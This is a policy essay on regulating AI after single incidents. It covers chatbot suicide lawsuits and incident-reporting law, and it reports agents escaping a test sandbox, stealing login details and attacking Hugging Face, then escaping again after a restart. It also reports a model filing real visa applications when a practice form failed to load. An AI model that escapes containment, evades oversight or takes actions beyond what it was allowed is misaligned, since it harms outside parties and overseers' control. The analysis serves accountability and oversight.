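The New York Times reported on the Setzer case in October 2024 and on the Raine case the day his parents sued. Campaigners had helped to prepare the second story. In its *Litigation Case Study*, the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit group, says it was an expert consultant on the launch of the suit and drove its messaging. A one-page *News Alert* (2025) later promised "bombshell evidence" that OpenAI had removed safeguards to increase engagement. The campaigners' involvement does not make the allegations false. OpenAI's published guidelines can show whether it changed the rules, but not why.

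The counts from Raine's log describe only one person, but they spread quickly, and Fortune (2025) repeated the 213 and the 1,275 the day after the suit. Fortune (2025) also described two broader studies. One tested chatbots with questions about suicide, though only one question at a time, and in the other, researchers posed as 13-year-olds. Both studies measured the quality of the replies, not how many users came to harm.

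On 16 September 2025 Raine's father, Matthew, and Garcia testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. A witness from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told the senators that nearly three in four teenagers had used AI companions. That figure described teenagers in general, but it measured how many had used the products, not how many had been harmed. A few days earlier, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies to explain how they measure their chatbots' effects on children, which was the only step in the sequence aimed at collecting the missing figures on harm.

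Altman made his own base-rate calculation that month in an interview with Tucker Carlson. He said that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and that about 10% of the world uses ChatGPT, so some 1,500 of those people had probably been talking to it. A company might use this estimate of deaths expected by coincidence in its defence, but Altman wondered whether ChatGPT could have said something better to those people.

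State senator Steve Padilla introduced California's law, SB 243, in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued and before Raine died. Garcia campaigned for it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October. Companies that offer companion chatbots must now make clear that the user is talking to software if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must maintain a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as the 988 lifeline in the United States. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind that user at least every three hours to take a break. Users injured by a violation can sue.

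No estimate existed of how many suicides chatbots cause, but legislators hardly needed one to require companies to refer people to a crisis line. The case for requiring a reminder every three hours was weaker, because no trial had shown that such reminders prevent harm. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but not how many users they had, so the reports will not give referral rates.

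The companies also changed their products. OpenAI described planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. A month later it introduced parental controls with alerts for parents, and by February 2026 it was preparing to let adults name a trusted contact, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations. Because OpenAI could search its own traffic, it had the best evidence of how many users were in distress, but it published its estimates only after it had introduced the parental controls and Newsom had signed SB 243.

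Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is deception, meaning that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. The eight share the same outside lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so they are closer to one legal judgment than to eight independent ones. By then researchers had searched hospital records in Denmark and Tennessee for patients whose illness chatbots had worsened. The states argue instead from examples of harm, warnings by whistleblowers and OpenAI's own promises, according to Bernard and Hendrix. This evidence suits a claim of deception, which depends on what a company promised and knew, but it can't support a claim about how dangerous ChatGPT is for the average user.

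### Why a named child outweighs a rate

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman called the availability heuristic. In a 1973 experiment they played people lists of 39 names, with 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly thought that the sex with the famous names had more names on the list. News coverage makes some deaths famous, which can make deaths of that kind seem more common than they are.

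A single identified victim may also move people more than statistics about many victims do. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, paid participants five dollars and invited them to donate some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. People who received both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story seems to have reduced sympathy for her. Maier, Wong and Feldman found no such identifiable-victim effect when they repeated the study with about 1,000 people and hypothetical donations, so the effect is less well established than its fame suggests.

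Lawmaking also depends on how people influence each other. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a process in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because more people express it. Some people repeat the belief because they take other people's concern as evidence, and some because they fear looking callous if they object. Activists, whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs", can start the process deliberately. One of the paper's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump. Residents' campaigning helped bring about a costly federal clean-up law in 1980, although Kuran and Sunstein considered the evidence of harm to health weak.

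The chatbot cases partly fit this description: there is a publicity campaign, the number of lawsuits is rising, and politicians gain little by asking how common such cases are. But a cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one. Press reports spread unfounded fear of the MMR vaccine, but they also pushed Grünenthal to withdraw thalidomide.

In 1988, Kasperson and colleagues proposed a broader theory, the social amplification of risk. According to the theory, journalists, campaigners and officials can each strengthen or weaken information about a danger as they pass it on, and the consequences, such as lawsuits and lost trust, can spread far beyond the original victims. The theory also covers risks that receive too little attention. Five of the eight ChatGPT cases described in the plaintiffs' motion concern deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, and three of the five people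 who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. But most of the political attention has gone to minors.

News coverage has matched harm poorly where researchers have compared the two. Combs and Slovic (1979) found that two American newspapers printed about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases together, although diseases killed almost 100 times as many people. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied about 5,000 natural disasters and estimated that a food shortage must kill nearly 40,000 people to have the same chance of television coverage as a volcano that kills one. They found that the United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games, so coverage affected what the government did. Nobody can make the same comparison for chatbots while the number of deaths they cause is unknown.

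News coverage can also change how often suicides happen. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020) pooled studies of news reports about celebrities' suicides and found that suicides rose by 13% in the following weeks. Deaths by the same method rose by 30% when the reports had named it. They found no clear effect from general reporting on suicide, and neither Setzer nor Raine was a celebrity. But the Raines' public complaint contains details that journalists should leave out under guidelines on reporting suicide.

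### What restrictions could cost

Critics of laws prompted by vivid cases worry that such laws will take help away from people whose stories are never told. Medicine has a precedent in the FDA's 2004 decision to put its strongest warning on antidepressants for young people. Bereaved parents had testified, and a pooled analysis of 24 trials had found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of patients on the drugs and 2% on placebo. None of the patients in those trials had died by suicide. Lu and colleagues (2014) estimated that antidepressant use among adolescents then fell by 31%, while their stand-in measure for suicide attempts rose by 22%. Other researchers have called that measure unreliable, and deaths did not clearly change, so the harm from the warning remains in dispute. Still, the FDA had evidence from randomised trials, and California had nothing comparable when it legislated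 on chatbots.

In a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 30 reported that it had stopped them from thinking about or attempting suicide. These are case reports too, with the usual weaknesses. The students had chosen to use the app, and nobody knows how many would have recovered without it. These reports should be treated the same way as the lawsuits. Chatbots might on balance prevent suicides or cause them, and nobody has the data to tell which.

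Rates matter most in judging remedies that burden users. By OpenAI's estimate, 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million people in late 2025, wrote messages showing possible suicidal plans or intent. Even if all of the 1,500 deaths a week that Altman estimated were among these users, only 1 in 800 of them would die that week. A rule that made ChatGPT end every such conversation would cut off hundreds of people for each person at immediate risk of death, and might well not help that person.

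### Warnings that nobody answered

The families' supporters can accept that arithmetic and still say that OpenAI failed in its duty. They say the company's own software recorded hundreds of warnings about one boy and nobody acted on them, and that OpenAI should have responded however many other teenagers were in danger. In a separate suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, the company has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The Raines' evidence is meant to rebut this kind of defence, since they say that OpenAI's systems did detect the danger.

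To win damages, the Raines still have to persuade a jury that the failure contributed to their son's death. Lawmakers can decide whether companies must respond to such warnings without settling that question, because they can learn from the log that there were warnings and what the company did about them.

OpenAI could answer that a flag is not the same as knowledge, since its software raises so many. How strong that answer is depends on what the company would have to do about a flag. If the flag is wrong, sending the number of a crisis line does almost no harm. Alerting a parent can do more, particularly to a teenager whose trouble is at home, and calling the police can do more still. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he feared that it would in effect ban minors from using chatbots. Two well-documented cases were enough to justify the duty to refer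 people to a crisis line, but to justify such a ban, legislators would have needed to know roughly how many teenagers chatbots harm and how many they help.

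## Reporting rules: which single AI events governments should act on

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The law was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face. But according to the state, OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

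### Why the break-in did not count

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical words, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Most of the definition requires physical harm or enormous damage. An event counts if someone is injured or killed because an outsider obtained a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or because the developer lost control of the model. It also counts if a "catastrophic risk" comes true, meaning a single event kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

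The remaining clause covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, though in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The scope of the law's exclusion for evaluations is also open to dispute. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the wording better, because the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

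They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, since the break-in caused limited financial harm and was far from causing mass injury. One counterargument is that the laws' own definition of catastrophic risk lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control, among the ways a catastrophe could start. The agents did both, though not on a catastrophic scale.

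Investigators usually find out only afterwards whether a single event shows that a risk has increased. Arnold and Llerena object that the states require a report only once someone has reached that conclusion, even though the report would help people reach it.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says Newsom should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). But OpenAI could have raised the same argument under SB 1047, which covered models acting autonomously without a user's request only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

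A duty to report the break-in itself would have changed little, because OpenAI announced it the day after connecting it with its own agents. A duty to report earlier events might have mattered more. On 5 July OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. If SB 53 had covered this, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, the day the agents reached the public internet. Neither law's reporting section lets the office that receives a report halt a test. The main benefit might have been that somebody at OpenAI would have had to put together what separate teams knew.

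### Four sets of rules in December 2026

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

The US federal government has instead published voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from its standards (NIST), signals-intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA) agencies. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The state columns in the table follow the statutes' text, as published by the legal site CounselStack for California and by the New York State Senate for the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

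| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union | US federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which events count | Death, injury or catastrophe, or deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | The same | Serious harm to health, property, the environment, basic rights or critical infrastructure | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls |
| Near misses | Only through the deception clause | Only through the deception clause | Not required | Included |
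| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code, depending on the harm | None that binds |
| Who investigates | The state reviews the report | The state reviews the report | The company, with no independent investigation required | The developer |
| What becomes public | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2028 | No routine sharing of lessons required | Voluntary disclosure |

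OpenAI told the EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, but OpenAI's report does not prove that the rules required it.

The federal agencies call their category a "control incident", and the break-in clearly qualifies. It would have qualified even if the agents had never left OpenAI's network, because the definition does not require harm to an outsider. The definition excludes cases in which someone else tricked the agent into misbehaving.

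Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a smaller case of this kind. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August, none of which the department processed. No state law would have required a report, but Anthropic told the government anyway. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must immediately disclose such incidents, and put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

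The state laws have two gaps. Their deadlines start only when the company learns of the event, so a company that seldom checks its records has longer to report. Anthropic found a January incident in August, through a deliberate search. The laws also require too little information. In California and New York, companies must report the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. They don't have to report how many similar runs they carried out, so the states' yearly summaries, like the AI incident databases, will count incidents without showing how many runs there were.

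### Reports for learning and reports for blame

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied how nine industries, including nuclear power, medicines and rail, collect incident reports. They reduce the design of such a system to seven choices: what it is for, who sends and receives reports, what types of incident it covers, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report arrives.

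The purpose of a reporting system constrains most of its other design choices. Wei and Heim find that few systems both help an industry learn from its failures and hold people responsible for harm, because people who expect a fine for what they report will report less. They suggest that a government that wants both may need two systems.

US aviation separates some reporting from punishment. The regulator, the FAA, can punish airlines and pilots, but it also runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, air traffic controllers, technicians and others. The best-known confidential channel, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, sends reports to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. According to the technology firm TinyFish, NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter and keeps no copy, and the FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations that people report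 within 10 days. Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders get no protection.

A reporting system can capture most events when many people can report the same one. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA, compared with a median of about 6% for drug reactions. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the collision reports and added details to another 7%. But a bird strike is easier to recognise than a drug reaction, and most AI incidents are probably more like drug reactions.

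An AI version of NASA's system would suit near misses better than break-ins. An engineer who found a test environment open to the internet could report it without fear, but an attack on a real company would count as an accident under aviation's rules and get no protection. Anonymity would also be harder to provide. Thousands of pilots can make the same mistake on the same approach, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of the test might identify the company even with every name removed.

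American law on AI reports currently mixes the two purposes. California and New York both exempt reports from public-records requests. But New York's office must consider passing them to the attorney general, who sues for penalties under the Act, and California's attorney general may pass them to other parts of government. Neither reporting section stops a state from using a candid report against the company that wrote it.

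California has meanwhile pursued OpenAI without any report under SB 53. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued in November, claiming that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Proving that requires evidence of what OpenAI knew beforehand. Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's own account of the warnings it missed, so the lawsuit may make other AI companies more reluctant to publish such accounts.

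### GovAI's seven recommendations

In a brief, GovAI argues that governments should change reporting rules so that the whole industry learns from incidents like this one. The table pairs each recommendation with a 2026 event it might have affected.

| Recommendation | Event it might have affected |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | Test environments were open to the internet by mistake before any agent attacked anyone |
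| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins all happened during tests |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, with its consent |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face announced a break-in four days before OpenAI recognised its own agents |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic's first search missed transcripts that contained a fourth incident |
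| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | California sued OpenAI after it had published its account |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them, and share the lessons | OpenAI closed the escape routes it knew about, and agents found another within a day of the restart |

Tracing agents may be the most useful of these and gets the least attention. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own but could not tell whose agents were behind it. If OpenAI had not worked out whose they were, people would have recorded the break-in as an ordinary hack by unknown criminals, not as an AI incident.

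The proposed legal protection, known as a safe harbour, is meant to address the fear that candid reports will be used in court. Hoefer points out that a good report states what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor needs. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper from the US policy institute IAPS, had already proposed such protection, together with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

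A broad safe harbour would let a reckless company escape the consequences by confessing promptly. If the protection covered only the report, and not the underlying facts, a court could still see logs and emails that lawyers obtained in the usual way. The report could not be used against the company, and victims would keep the evidence they would have had without it. Some companies would still under-report, because lawyers could use their reports to work out where to look for evidence.

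### Too many reports, and too few companies

A regulator that asks for near misses could receive more reports than it can read. The federal practices define a near miss as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. Read literally, that definition could cover every harmless run in Anthropic's first search, which would give a regulator about 23,500 near misses for each run that ended in a break-in.

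It would make more sense to report the fault once, with the number of runs it affected. A company could report, for example, that a faulty configuration had exposed 10,000 runs, two of which led to an attack. The report would be short and would include the denominator that the current state forms leave out. Arnold and Llerena also suggest that companies could report less urgent events periodically, in aggregated and anonymised form. For serious events, they could send a brief notice immediately and the details later, so that engineers are not writing reports while they are still trying to stop an attack.

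Even a manageable number of reports is useless if nobody follows them up. Most drug-safety signals go untested, even though drug regulators have decades of practice and far more staff than the state offices that will receive AI reports. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that each cybersecurity reporting rule should serve a stated public purpose. By that test, a state that plans no investigations has little reason to collect detailed reports.

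Many organisations fall outside the rules. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a business that only uses an agent has no duty to report under them. Irregular, the firm that built the test environments in Anthropic's incidents, does not appear to be covered, and the UK government's own AI testers certainly are not. New York's fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a smaller company that trains such a model must report but faces no fine under the Act if it doesn't.

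Voluntary agreements could fill some of this gap. In September 2026, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and asked AI companies to form a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The companies already had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how they were using that agreement.

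OpenAI now supports a stronger law and has asked for amendments, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request may be partly self-interested, since large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. But a rule that also bound OpenAI's competitors would remove one disadvantage of being candid, which is looking worse than companies that say nothing.

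### How much evidence a rule needs

Some opponents of AI regulation say that lawmakers should wait for evidence of harm. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for example, published an essay called *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. In the most direct reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that requiring too much of it leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, particularly those that are new or hard to study. They therefore think the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence, and they list 15 ways to do this, including incident reporting.

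They also point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. This is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but a weaker reason to regulate AI now. By 1965 researchers had followed large groups of smokers and non-smokers for years, so lawmakers who waited were ignoring a measured rate of harm. Nobody has measured the rate of most harms that people attribute to AI.

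Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, disagrees with this view less than is often assumed from his and his co-authors' call for "science- and evidence-based" policy. In a 2025 article in *Science*, they argued that policy should rest on evidence and also speed up its production. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had commissioned, counts modelling and historical experience as evidence, as well as observed harm. It recommends requiring developers to report adverse events and allowing users to do so. SB 53, which followed three months later, defines reportable events much more narrowly, although it lets members of the public send in reports, which the state may review.

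So both groups would support requiring OpenAI to report the break-in. They still disagree about rules that restrict what companies may do because of harms that have not happened yet.

The argument for acting early is that some harms are too large to wait for. If an AI system could kill thousands of people, a government that waited until it could estimate how often such disasters happen would have to let several occur first. This objection applies to SB 53's thresholds, since a state would probably learn of 50 deaths without a report. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA knew the mechanism and had calculated the risk, but the second crash showed that the calculation was wrong.

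The usual form of the argument is to multiply the size of the loss by its probability. Suppose a reporting rule costs $10 million a year and the disaster it guards against would cost $1 billion, the amount in SB 53. The rule is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by at least one percentage point. Banning some kinds of AI at a cost of $50 billion a year could never be worth it by this calculation, because the ban would cost more each year than the disaster.

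But if someone describes a disaster costing $100 trillion, the same ban is worth having even if it lowers the chance by only 1 in 2,000. By the rule of three, it would take 6,000 years without a disaster to show that the yearly chance was below 1 in 2,000. Nobody can refute such a claim with data, so anybody with a frightening enough story can justify any measure. Someone could also use this reasoning to argue against the ban, by describing a plague that only unrestricted AI would cure.

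Before acting on a single event, a government should identify the steps that could lead from it to the feared disaster, and at least some of those steps should have been observed. The Hugging Face break-in partly meets this standard. Investigators have documented that agents escaped, coordinated, stole login details and attacked an outside party. Nobody has observed agents going on to cause mass injury, so the incident supports rules about containing agents during tests much better than it supports a ban on training them. Governments should also consider how much a measure costs and how easily they can undo it, because a mistake is easier to correct when the measure is inexpensive and reversible.

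### From one report to a lasting rule

These considerations suggest a graded response, in which the least burdensome and most reversible measures need the least evidence. A single credible report would be enough for governments to require a company to preserve its records. If the records supported the report, an investigation and a look-back review would follow, then temporary limits if the fault was serious. Permanent rules would follow only if there was evidence about how often the fault occurred. Parts of this approach already appear in the federal practices, GovAI's brief, and Arnold and Llerena's article.

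Preserving evidence makes sense even for a story that proves nothing, such as a bare report that someone became psychotic after using ChatGPT. The chat log can be informative, and it may disappear if nobody asks for it. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning never saw the conversation he blamed. The federal practices call for developers to collect and retain evidence, and GovAI wants the law to specify which data to keep. A rule would have to deal with users' right to delete their conversations, and it would not help if a company never recorded the important details, such as what an agent did on somebody else's server.

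An investigation should follow when the record shows that the AI system did what the report describes, and it should include a search for similar cases. Anthropic ran such a search after OpenAI's announcement, though no law required it. GovAI wants independent investigators for sufficiently serious cases and near misses, and Arnold and Llerena want officials to have investigative powers. Neither proposal guarantees the right answer, since Anthropic had complete logs and still had to withdraw its first explanation. An outside team with six days and restricted access could make the same mistake, so a regulator should treat the first report as provisional and ask for another after re-runs.

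Governments need a stronger case to impose temporary limits, but they don't need to know how often such incidents happen. Limits are best suited to incidents where the cause is clear, the same fault probably exists in every copy of the system, and the next occurrence could be much worse. California's freeway ban on Waymo's cars met these conditions. A single suicide linked to a chatbot does not, because the cause remains in dispute.

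AI companies now set the limits on their own agents. Under the federal practices, developers should shut down undesired activity and verify containment before they resume. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls. But OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart its tests in July, and the agents escaped again. A regulator with the power to require an outside check before a restart might have prevented that escape, if it had known about the compromise and could have sent someone competent within days.

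Stopping tests makes it harder for companies to find out what their models can do. If only one company has to stop, the pause may do more to change which company leads than to reduce the danger. A limit should therefore be narrow, such as a ban on running hacking tests with any route to the internet, and it should expire unless the regulator renews it. The Janssen vaccine pause lasted ten days and was meant to answer a definite question. A pause without such a question is likely to end when people's attention moves elsewhere, or not to end at all.

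The evidence behind permanent rules also goes out of date. Claude Mythos 5's successor did far better in the UK testers' scenarios, so a legislature that spent a year studying the older model would have written a rule for an outdated product. Rules about keeping logs, containing agents and counting runs go out of date less easily than rules about how a particular model behaves.

Someone also has to decide which step an incident calls for. Under the federal practices, developers should score the severity of incidents, but severity scores are still listed among the areas for future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 specialists, likewise leaves evidence collection and information sharing for later. Until there is an agreed scale, companies will grade their own incidents. OpenAI's staff, for example, decided that the test could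 continue after an alert about the agents' message board on 27 June.

The graded response would miss harms that never produce a first report, such as most wrongly refused loans. To find these harms, a government would have to test samples of decisions routinely rather than wait for complaints.
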